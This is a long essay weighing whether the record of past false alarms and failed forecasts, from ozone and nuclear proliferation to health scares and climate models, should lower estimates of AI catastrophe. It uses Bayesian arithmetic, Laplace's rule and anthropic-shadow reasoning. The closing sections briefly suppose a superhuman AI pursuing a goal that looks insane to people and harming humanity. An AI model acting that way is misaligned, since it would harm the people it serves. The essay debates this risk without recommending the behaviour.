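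Since about 2000, ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole appeared. If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official scientific assessment of 2022 (cited by the UN's weather agency, WMO, in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026 (from the American atmospheric agency NOAA's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*).

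A single year provides very little evidence about this recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, because an unusually strong ring of winds kept the polar air cold for longer. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, and quotes Newman's estimate that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. It also reports that recovery is expected only by the 2070s. Weather still changes the hole more from one year to the next than a quarter of a century of falling chlorine has, so the case that a disaster was averted depends on the model.

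### Kennedy's fifteen to twenty-five

At a press conference in March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By the end of the 1970s six or seven did, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal. Nine countries have them today: the first four plus China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never admitted having them.

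Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and he feared these numbers "unless we are successful". His forecast was therefore conditional, and governments did act. They agreed a partial test ban that summer and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. Inspection matters because a country may want the bomb mainly out of fear that its neighbour is building one.

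American guarantees removed another motive, because an ally that trusts the United States to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary, has less need of its own. South Korea's trust weakened in 1971, when the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there, and President Park Chung-hee soon started a secret weapons programme. American officials discovered it and warned him that he was risking the whole alliance. They also pressed France not to sell him a plant for extracting plutonium. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and dropped the plant the following year. This case is closer to a fair test than most, because the same country moved towards the bomb when the guarantee looked doubtful and away from it when keeping the guarantee depended on stopping. But it doesn't show how much of the reversal was due to the promise of protection and how much to the threat of losing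 it.

Countries that sign a treaty against nuclear weapons may be those that didn't want them anyway. Mueller, who thinks most alarms about nuclear weapons were overblown, has argued that few governments ever saw much use for them. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for how likely each country was to commit to the treaty in the first place, and still found that it had made countries considerably less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all joined but still worked on weapons in secret.

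Around thirty countries have at some time explored building a nuclear bomb, and only ten have built one, including South Africa, which dismantled its six around 1990. Sweden went quite far before giving up in the 1960s. Enough countries were interested to make Kennedy's lower figure believable, and treaties and security guarantees probably kept several of them from going ahead. Twenty-five seems too many even without the treaty, because most of the thirty lost interest early.

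### Near misses

Nuclear war remains an undecided case. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew were exhausted and out of contact with Moscow. An intelligence officer on board later said that the captain thought war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped calm him down. Other veterans have doubted that the captain came so close to firing.

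On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few and told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket flames. Petrov may not have been the last safeguard, because his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm the attack whatever he had said.

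One could read both stories as proof that the safeguards worked. But nobody had designed them to work this way. The Soviet navy had sent the submarine out with a nuclear weapon and no reliable link to Moscow, and the warning system had failed outright. How often such things could happen without a war is partly a matter of arithmetic. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, which makes 77 years in which two hostile countries have been able to fight a nuclear war. If the risk had been the same every year, the chances would be:

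| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of no war in 77 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

The long peace is strong evidence against the view that nuclear war was almost certain, which Morgenthau held in 1979. It is little help in choosing between lower rates, since a peace this long is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. The difference matters because over the next 77 years a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent adds up to a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war, and 1 per cent adds up to a 54 per cent chance.

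## How often do warnings prove false when someone counts?

Warnings can look reliable or worthless depending on whether you pick cases like the ozone layer or the famines predicted for the 1970s. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting the false warnings in a whole set. Their results range from about one in twenty to about two in five, largely because they counted different things.

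### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Supporters of the precautionary principle think governments should act on plausible evidence of harm without waiting for proof. Critics reply that this leads to rules against dangers that don't exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collects 88 cases in which someone had accused regulators of overreacting. The cases came from interviews with experts and a literature search for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation".

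They accepted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the risk didn't exist. They defined high confidence as a probability of at least 67 per cent. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), give a verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
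| Real risk | 28 | There is a hazard, and people or nature are exposed to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Somebody raised the alarm but regulators did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
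| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk can increase another | Nitrites in bacon, which prevent botulism but can form carcinogens |
| False alarm | 4 | Regulators acted, and the risk was not there | Saccharin |

Saccharin, a sweetener, gave rats bladder cancer, so from 1977 American manufacturers had to print a warning on the label. Scientists later found that the mechanism was specific to rats. For about twenty years, American regulators also approved almost no new uses of radiation to kill germs in food, although irradiated food turned out to be safe. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus to ruin much of the crop again, but the fungus did far less damage than the year before.

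People died because of the fourth false alarm. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and earlier new strains had always led to major epidemics. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

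Doctors had vaccinated about 40 million people by December, when the government stopped the programme. It had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The flu never came back. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was defensible, given what scientists knew. But one government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu reappeared, and the committee never properly discussed his idea.

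### Does the standard of proof decide the result?

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that Hansen and colleagues had called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He complained, for example, that they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and a company's contamination of its own product as evidence of a real risk.

For example, they call benzene in Perrier mineral water a real risk, but in 1990 American regulators estimated that drinking a pint a day for many years would add about one in a million to a person's lifetime risk of cancer. Yet they put mad cow disease among the undecided cases, although its human form had killed more than 170 people in Britain by 2013.

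The rule that regulators must have acted also excludes some obvious false alarms. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was false and did harm by frightening parents away from vaccination, but health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Some alarms that regulators didn't act on were true. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections before its maker withdrew it.

Four false alarms in 88 cases is 5 per cent. Adding all 11 unregulated alarms would raise the share to 17 per cent, and also adding the 32 undecided cases would raise it to 53 per cent. The true figure is probably well below 53 per cent because many of these warnings were at least partly right, but the definition of a false alarm affects the result more than anything else in the count.

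Another problem, which no definition can fix, is that every case was on the list because a critic had already called it an overreaction. About a third came at least partly from *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a collection by the American Council on Science and Health, which argues against what it sees as exaggerated health fears and has accepted money from industry. Hansen and Tickner confirmed only two of the 28 cases they credit to this collection as false alarms. Their study is therefore good evidence that critics are too quick to allege false alarms, but it can't show what share of all warnings are false.

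### Thirty-one warnings from before 1972

The sociologist Allan Mazur had a better sample, because someone else had chosen it. He re-examined 31 health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a list of public controversies over technology that Edward Lawless published in 1977. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's 2004 book, reports that he judged 18 valid and 13, or 42 per cent, mistaken.

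With so few cases, the share among similar warnings could plausibly range from about 26 to 59 per cent. Lawless also picked controversies, so his sample may leave out warnings that everyone accepted at once.

Mazur looked for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings were true. Warnings that reached the press through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity made no difference. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides in 1962, was an exception, since she wrote as a journalist and citizen.

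Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur as the source of seven alleged false alarms on their list, but they confirmed none of the seven as false. They classified two of them, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as "real risk". Their count therefore differs from Mazur's partly because they judged the same cases differently.

### Asbestos and other missed warnings

A missed warning is a harm that occurred even though someone had pointed it out, or one that people had wrongly dismissed. The European Environment Agency published 14 case studies of such harms in 2001, in the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The editors also asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. The second volume, published in 2013, included Hansen and Tickner's chapter.

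Asbestos is the best known of the 14. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that its dust was injuring workers. In 1906 a French inspector described about 50 deaths among workers at a textile mill. In 1930 British government investigators examined 363 asbestos workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. The government regulated dust the following year, but only in part of the industry, and Britain didn't ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

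More than 2,000 people a year in Britain still die of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes and that usually appears decades after exposure. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

These numbers show how much harm a missed warning can do, but the editors chose cases in which things had gone wrong, so the volumes can't show how often that happens. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", meaning missed warnings. That comparison doesn't work, because the false alarms were collected by critics of regulation and the missed warnings by people studying its failures.

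Damage to the ozone layer has been listed both as an alleged false alarm and as a missed warning. A 1994 book had dismissed it as a scare, so Hansen and Tickner examined it among the alleged false alarms and called it a real risk. The first volume of *Late Lessons* (contents listed in Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings*) treats it as a missed warning. Governments responded too slowly to prevent the Antarctic hole but averted a much larger loss, so the classification depends on which harm the scorer considers.

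### Climate models since 1970

In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues looked for early papers that projected both the world's average temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. They found 14 projections in 11 papers from 1970 to 1993, and added one from each of the first three reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

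Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the temperatures measured after their publication, four had too much warming and three had too little. A projection counted as consistent if any difference fell within the statistical uncertainty.

A climate model can get the temperature wrong for two reasons. It may misrepresent how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or the modellers may have guessed wrongly how much gas people would emit. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues used forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other pollution. They calculated

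implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projects 0.6 °C of warming from 1 watt per square metre. Its implied warming is about 2.2 °C. If people then emit less, so that forcing rises by only half a watt and the temperature by 0.3 °C, the projection was twice too high, but the model was right about the climate.

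On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The best-known failure is a 1988 scenario by the climate scientist James Hansen, which he called perhaps the most plausible of his three. It overestimated warming by about 54 per cent, but it also assumed that forcing would rise 27 per cent faster than it did. After correcting for the forcing error, the model was roughly 20 per cent too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty.

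The count of 14 out of 17 is less impressive than it sounds, because several projections came from the same model with different emissions. Some of the early projections were also right partly by luck. Their models left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

Still, this is good evidence that a tested mechanism can beat extrapolation. Scientists in the early 1970s thought the world had been cooling for decades, so anyone who extended the trend would have forecast more cooling. An explicit model is not enough, though. World3 was explicit too, but the collapse it projected depended on a stock of resources that nobody could measure, whereas physicists had measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Hausfather and colleagues scored forecasts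 of temperature, not of the damage that warming would do.

### Forecasts that nobody could score

Most forecasts are much harder to score. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), Mullins and her team reviewed 769 forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that wanted to know how far it could trust predictions ten or more years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and reports from NASA and the UN.

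A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1980 for the year 2000 therefore had to come true between 1994 and 2006. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts that the team could check succeeded, or 35 per cent. Forecasts based on numerical trends did best, with 48 per cent succeeding, compared with 16 per cent of those based on expert opinion. The missed dates were about as likely to be too early as too late.

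The team left more than 300 usable forecasts unscored because it ran short of time or couldn't find good enough evidence. The success rate would be 20 per cent if all of those had failed and 63 per cent if all had come true. Some forecasts were very poorly worded, such as those that referred to the "lower middle class" without giving an income. In 1964 a panel predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon, although American soldiers had already carried one, the bazooka, in the Second World War.

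Even when forecasts are scored, the result depends on who scores them. Mullins gives the IPCC's first report 4 successes out of 15 (26.7 per cent, misprinted as 6.7 in her table). Hausfather and colleagues found the same report's temperature projection consistent with what happened. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 inventions they thought very likely by 2000. A panel described in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) judged about 40 per cent of the forecasts good and timely. Hines, a futurist who marked the list himself, counted 49 per cent as successes and thought another quarter had come close.

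Few of these were warnings. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This is the most useful result for judging warnings, because a hazard forecast is usually a prediction about effects.

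### Predictions that nobody made

Popular lists of failed warnings rarely use any of these methods, and some entries seem to be invented. The most popular is a prediction, attributed to *The Times* in 1894, that horse manure would bury every street in London nine feet deep within fifty years. The story spread from a 2004 magazine article by the historian Stephen Davies, who gave no reference for it. In 2018 Rose Wild, a journalist at *The Times*, reported that the paper could find no such article in its archive. Horse manure was a real nuisance in Victorian cities, but there is no good evidence that the forecast was made.

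Before Germany's first steam railway opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835, Bavaria's leading medical board supposedly warned that the speed would give passengers a brain disease and that even spectators needed a high fence to protect them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges tried to trace this warning and reported in 1994 that nobody had found the document. The story seems to have first appeared in print about half a century after the line opened. Some doctors did worry about trains, and in 1862 *The Lancet* published a long inquiry into the health effects of rail travel, but it dealt with more ordinary problems such as vibration and fatigue.

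Real quotations can mislead too, if a writer picks them because the predictions in them failed. Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new things, published *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). It sets quotations from Ehrlich beside quotations from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. A writer using a collection of ignored warnings could instead put Yudkowsky beside Lucy Deane, and that comparison would be equally selective.

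Compilers also tend to mark a warning as failed if society survived and people liked the invention. In *The Doomers Were Right* (2025), the blogger algon33 argues that many of these warnings came true: books did make people worse at memorising long poems, television and the internet did destroy people's ability to read complex works, and weaving machines did put textile workers out of work. algon33 accepts that the warnings were often exaggerated and that the benefits were worth the losses, but points out that those who gave the warnings might not have agreed.

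The weavers are a sound example, since nearly all of Britain's handloom cotton weavers disappeared within a few decades. The claim about television is weaker, because the essay offers no evidence for it, and "destroy" is too strong when many people still read difficult books. A fair scorer would record how large the harm was and compare it with the harm in the warning, because it would be careless to count every partial loss as a success for the pessimists or every survival as a failure for them.

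### What a fair count would need

A researcher would have to set the rule for choosing warnings before checking how they turned out. For example, the researcher might take every warning of serious harm on the front pages of three national newspapers in 1985, including those that readers have since forgotten. Mazur came close to this by using Lawless's list.

The researcher would need a separate category for averted harms. Without one, they would have to count the prediction of the worst ozone loss either as a false alarm, because the loss never happened, or as a correct forecast, which would be wrong for the same reason.

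The warnings would also need probabilities. Suppose forty people each warn of a different disaster and give it a 10 per cent chance. If four of the disasters happen, the forecasters as a group were exactly right, but someone could still list the other thirty-six warnings as failed predictions. None of the counts described here combines a rule set in advance, stated probabilities and a separate verdict for averted harms.

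## Do past false alarms make an AI catastrophe less likely?

Nobody has made a fair count of past warnings, but many writers draw conclusions about AI from the ones they remember. In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, Bailey (2023) lists failed predictions, including a forecast by the head of the Smithsonian Institution that 75 per cent of animal species would be extinct before 2000, and a geologist's warning in 2002 that oil output would peak around 2022 and might lead to human extinction. Bailey thinks this record is a reason to take fears about AI "with a grain of salt". He was answering an open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and hundreds of others asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months.

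### Who argues from the record

A Pessimists Archive essay likens Eliezer Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich, who said the end would come "sometime in the next 15 years". The essay calls both men fatalists who have staked too much of their reputation on doom to reconsider, and adds that evolution has left people prone to see doom where there is none. After Ehrlich died, *America's worst public intellectual, RIP*, published by Faster, Please!, also compared the two. It notes that Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* about twenty times between 1968 and 1981, and asks readers to imagine Yudkowsky with an audience that size.

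In Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor offers a theory of why such fears recur. He thinks popular fears of a technological apocalypse began only after the First World War and have followed much the same course each time. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Some of them then argue vividly in public, on much weaker assumptions, that it will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor concludes that readers should wait for an argument with no missing steps before accepting the AI forecasts, but he doesn't conclude that the forecasts are false.

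The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known sceptic. Aaronson, in *Review of Steven Pinker’s Enlightenment Now*, reports that Pinker's 2018 book groups the fear of AI with the Y2K bug and people carrying signs that say "REPENT". In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". In a November essay, he put Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three.

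Together, these writers make a stronger argument than a list of failed predictions would. Intelligent people with data have repeatedly expected technology to bring catastrophe, and they were believed for reasons that had little to do with actual supplies of coal or wheat. Audiences like stories of catastrophe, and the people who tell them become attached to them. If the same pressures would produce warnings about AI whether or not AI was dangerous, the warnings are very weak evidence of danger.

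### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024 Alexander replied to a much cruder version of the argument on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Someone had posted a long thread about people who once feared coffee, arguing that fears about AI would look just as silly. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and tried to find a way to make sense of it.

It is unclear what general pattern past false alarms are supposed to show. The pattern may be that most technologies turn out fine, but people also cite overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Or it may be that predictions of doom are always wrong, since the world has never ended. But the people who warned of overpopulation mostly expected mass death, not human extinction, and mass death has happened repeatedly, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

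A third possibility is that the coffee example is only a reminder that worried people can be mistaken. Alexander admits that his own side argues like this. The AI researcher Stuart Russell often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had liked the story as a warning against calling superhuman AI impossible, but he later decided that one example can refute only the few people who are completely certain.

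The coffee example might also stand for a long list of needless panics that the reader already knows about. The argument then depends on whether needless panics outnumber the dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Alexander suspects that nobody has established this and that it may be impossible to do so. Allan Mazur did try, using old health warnings, but he judged most of them valid, so his result does not support the coffee argument.

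Finally, coffee might be one small piece of evidence among many, like the remark that Russia has good tanks in an argument about who will win a war. Here Alexander makes his most useful point, which is about how the speaker found the example. A case that someone came across by chance should shift the listener's opinion slightly. A case that he went looking for should shift it hardly at all, because anyone who looks will find one. (The fear of coffee wasn't even silly. Kings worried that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that some of them did.)

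He is right about coffee, but he doesn't address the stronger version of the argument, in which a common cause produces warnings whether or not there is any danger. Assessing that version takes some arithmetic.

### How much is a warning worth?

Bayes's rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Imagine 1,000 new technologies, of which ten, or 1 per cent, could cause a catastrophe. People warn about nine of the ten dangerous ones. They also warn about 20 per cent of the 990 harmless ones, which makes 198 false alarms. There are then 207 warnings, and nine are right:

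P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.043

A warning therefore raises the probability of danger from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. The result depends heavily on how readily people warn about harmless things:

| Share of harmless technologies that people warn about | False alarms | Correct warnings | Chance of danger, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 9 | 15% |
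| 20% | 198 | 9 | 4.3% |
| 50% | 495 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 90% | 891 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 990 | 9 | 0.9% |

If 20 per cent of harmless technologies draw warnings, about 96 per cent of all warnings are false. Pessimists could be wrong 198 times out of 207, and each warning should still more than quadruple our estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous. People who argue from the record often miss this because they look only at how many warnings were false. The value of a warning also depends on how many harmless technologies, which nobody lists, drew no warning.

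If Landau-Taylor is right that the public always wants an apocalypse and writers always supply one, nearly every harmless technology will attract a warning. In the table, once 90 per cent of harmless technologies do, a warning is no longer evidence of danger, and the probability returns to the 1 per cent it was before anyone gave one. Even if every harmless technology attracted a warning, the probability would fall only to 0.9 per cent.

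A warning is evidence of safety only if harmless technologies are more likely to attract warnings than dangerous ones. Suppose people warned about 20 per cent of harmless technologies but only 10 per cent of dangerous ones. A warning would then halve the probability of danger, to 0.5 per cent. This could happen if companies with ordinary products exaggerated how powerful those products were to attract investors, while companies with dangerous products kept quiet to avoid regulation. But someone would need to show that AI companies behave this way, and a list of failed predictions doesn't show that. Even if they do, the reassurance would be limited, because the same pattern implies that most dangerous technologies arrive without warning.

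By the same arithmetic, adding the coffee case barely changes the estimate. If a reader had based the figure of 20 per cent on a hundred harmless technologies, coffee would make it 21 false alarms in 101. The chance that a warned-of technology is dangerous would then drop from 4.3 per cent to 4.2. Even this drop would be justified only if the reader had come across the coffee story by chance.

The starting figure of 1 per cent was invented, and everything in the table depends on it. With a starting figure of 10 per cent, the same warning would raise the probability to 33 per cent. People who cite the record may mean that it should set the starting figure. They would argue that because technology has never destroyed civilisation, the chance that the next technology will do so must be small.

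### Biscuits and mammoths

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when something has never happened. He assumed that at the outset every possible rate r, from 0 to 1, is equally likely. The chance of seeing n harmless cases in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, so high rates quickly become implausible as harmless cases pile up. Averaging over the rates that remain gives the chance that the next case will be harmful:

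∫ r(1 − r)ⁿ dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1/(n + 2)

After eight harmless cases, for example, the chance is one in ten. Anyone who applies this to AI has to decide what counts as a case:

| Reference class | Harmless cases | Chance that the next one is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Machines more capable than people at everything | 0 | 50% |
| Physics experiments that scientists feared might destroy the world (the first atomic bomb and the New York and Geneva colliders) | 3 | 20% |
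| A typical list of failed doomsday predictions | 50 | 1.9% |
| Inventions patented in the United States | more than 12 million | less than one in 12 million |

The arithmetic is right in every row of the table, but the estimates range from 50 per cent to almost zero, and neither extreme is credible. The rule gives 50 per cent for anything without precedent, so even a harmless new product would have an even chance of ending civilisation. The near-zero estimate comes from counting patents, which are mostly for things like hinges and shampoo that nobody ever thought dangerous.

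A pessimist can also choose a reference class in which the harm did occur. Aaronson, a computer scientist, imagines a mammoth who isn't worried by the first humans, because he is much bigger and stronger and thinks cleverness is only one advantage among many. Australia, New Zealand and Madagascar all lost most of their largest animals after people arrived. If harm has occurred in s of n cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance of harm in the next case at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so three cases out of three give 80 per cent. But comparing AI to the arrival of a cleverer species is also a choice, and it assumes much of what Yudkowsky is trying to prove.

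Laplace saw the limits of estimating odds by counting past cases. From 5,000 years of recorded history, or 1,826,213 days, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to one that the Sun would rise again tomorrow. He added that anyone who understood why it rises would be far more confident. People count past cases when they don't know how a thing works. Before anyone can do this for AI, they have to decide whether AI is more like a biscuit or a human hunter, and that requires an argument about what AI can do.

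### Catastrophes that leave nobody to record them

Landau-Taylor observes that civilisation has not yet been destroyed. Anyone able to write about the subject would observe the same, so every list of extinction forecasts will contain only failed ones, however dangerous the world is.

This selection effect is severe for extinction but mild for anything smaller. A famine, a bombed city or a failed bank leaves witnesses, so the absence of mass famine in the 1970s is good evidence against Ehrlich's forecast. A good record can still mislead survivors. Aaronson imagines an optimistic book published in 1923 about how much life had improved for Europe's Jews since their emancipation. Its author could reasonably have said that an absurd number of things would have to go wrong at once to undo the progress. The example shows that a sensible forecast based on a good record can be horribly wrong, but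 it doesn't show how often, because Aaronson chose it knowing what came next, much as critics of pessimism choose Ehrlich.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tried to measure the effect of missing witnesses in a 2010 paper called *Anthropic Shadow*. They had natural disasters in mind, such as asteroid impacts and enormous volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces in the ground. Picture 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 50 per cent chance of a giant impact during some period. Only one in ten of the planets that are hit keeps its intelligent life. Afterwards there are 500 inhabited planets that escaped and 50 that were hit and recovered. Astronomers on the 550 inhabited planets compare notes and find craters on only 9 per cent of them, though the true risk was 50 per cent. In general, if P is the chance of an impact and Q the chance of surviving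 one, the share of inhabited planets with a crater is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

As the chance of surviving a disaster approaches zero, so does the share of survivors who would find one in their past, however likely the disaster was. "Anthropic Shadow" is named after this missing part of the record, and concludes that people underestimate the risk of the disasters most likely to kill them all.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagreed in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He denies that the record biases our estimates as a sample of survivors usually would. The dispute depends on whether people should count their own survival as evidence. Suppose an astronomer starts out thinking that the risk of an impact on her planet was equally likely to have been 50 per cent or 5 per cent, and then finds no crater.

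- If she takes her existence for granted, finding no crater had a 91 per cent chance at the higher risk and a 99.5 per cent chance at the lower. She has learned almost nothing, and should favour the lower risk by only 52 to 48.
- If she counts being alive as part of what she has learned, then being alive on an undamaged planet had a 50 per cent chance at the higher risk and a 95 per cent chance at the lower. She should favour the lower risk by about 66 to 34.

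An immortal watching from a safe distance would do the second calculation, with no shadow to correct for. The philosopher John Leslie's story of the firing squad supports this calculation. If fifty marksmen shoot at a prisoner and he finds himself alive, he has good reason to think they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have observed his own death. Someone who defends the shadow can answer that a universe with enough planets was bound to have survivors somewhere, and that she is one of them. Philosophers still disagree, but the firing squad argument seems hard to rebut.

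The answer matters little for AI, because nobody has lived alongside a superhuman AI and so there is no run of earlier AI disasters that survivors might be failing to see. The shadow could at most weaken the reassurance we take from having survived so far. It could never be evidence that a danger is real. Even without the shadow, our survival offers little reassurance about AI. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the roughly 200,000 years that our species has lasted to estimate the risk of extinction from natural causes, and found that it was almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. That record can't put a similar limit on the risk from AI, because it comes from a time without AI.

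### Alarm and argument

A long record of false alarms is a fair reason to give less weight to a person's worry as evidence that a disaster is coming. It has much less bearing on their explanation of how the disaster would happen, which other people can check for themselves. For example, the physicists at Los Alamos had to calculate whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the air, because they could not have settled the question by looking at past predictions that failed.

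Past failures count against an argument that repeats an old mistake. The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) discusses Ehrlich's later claim that civilisation was almost certain to collapse within decades. His failed 1968 forecast didn't prove the later claim wrong, but it was a reason for suspicion, because he might still be relying on the same false premises. Landau-Taylor uses the record in a similar way. He finds that every popular apocalyptic prediction since the First World War leaps from "this could happen in principle" to "this will happen soon". A reader can check whether an argument about AI makes the same leap. If it does, that step would be weak even if no earlier prediction had failed.

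According to Aaronson, Pinker also argues in his book that intelligence is a collection of special skills, that an AI would want to dominate people only if someone built it that way, and that no machine could carry out a brilliant plan without factories, materials and human help. Pinker adds that a truly intelligent system would understand what its instructions meant, so it wouldn't turn the universe into paperclips because of a badly worded order. Aaronson replies that these points conflict, because if skills can be separated from motives, a machine could put great skill into a goal that looks insane to us, as people sometimes do. This exchange has nothing to do with Y2K, and Pinker's conclusion depends on whether he is right about intelligence rather than on the failed prophecies. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander's answer to Pinker's September letter, also deals mostly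 with what AI systems can do.

The record of past false alarms is more relevant to people who can't check a technical argument about AI and have to take it on trust, as most people do. Jevons's 1865 book on coal was careful and full of figures, and many readers at the time must have found it convincing. Someone who notices that, say, nine out of ten convincing arguments for disaster have failed should not give the next one a 95 per cent chance of being right merely because she can't find the flaw in it. She might give it 10 per cent. That would still be a serious risk of extinction, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

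A particular forecaster's record also matters. Pessimists Archive borrows a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go without ending before one admits that the reason for expecting it to end was wrong. Bayes's rule can answer this if the forecaster gives a timetable. Suppose a reader assigns a 50 per cent probability to the claim that catastrophe is certain within twenty years and equally likely in each year. After five years without catastrophe, she should lower that probability to 43 per cent, after ten years to 33 per cent, after fifteen to 20 per cent, and after twenty to zero.

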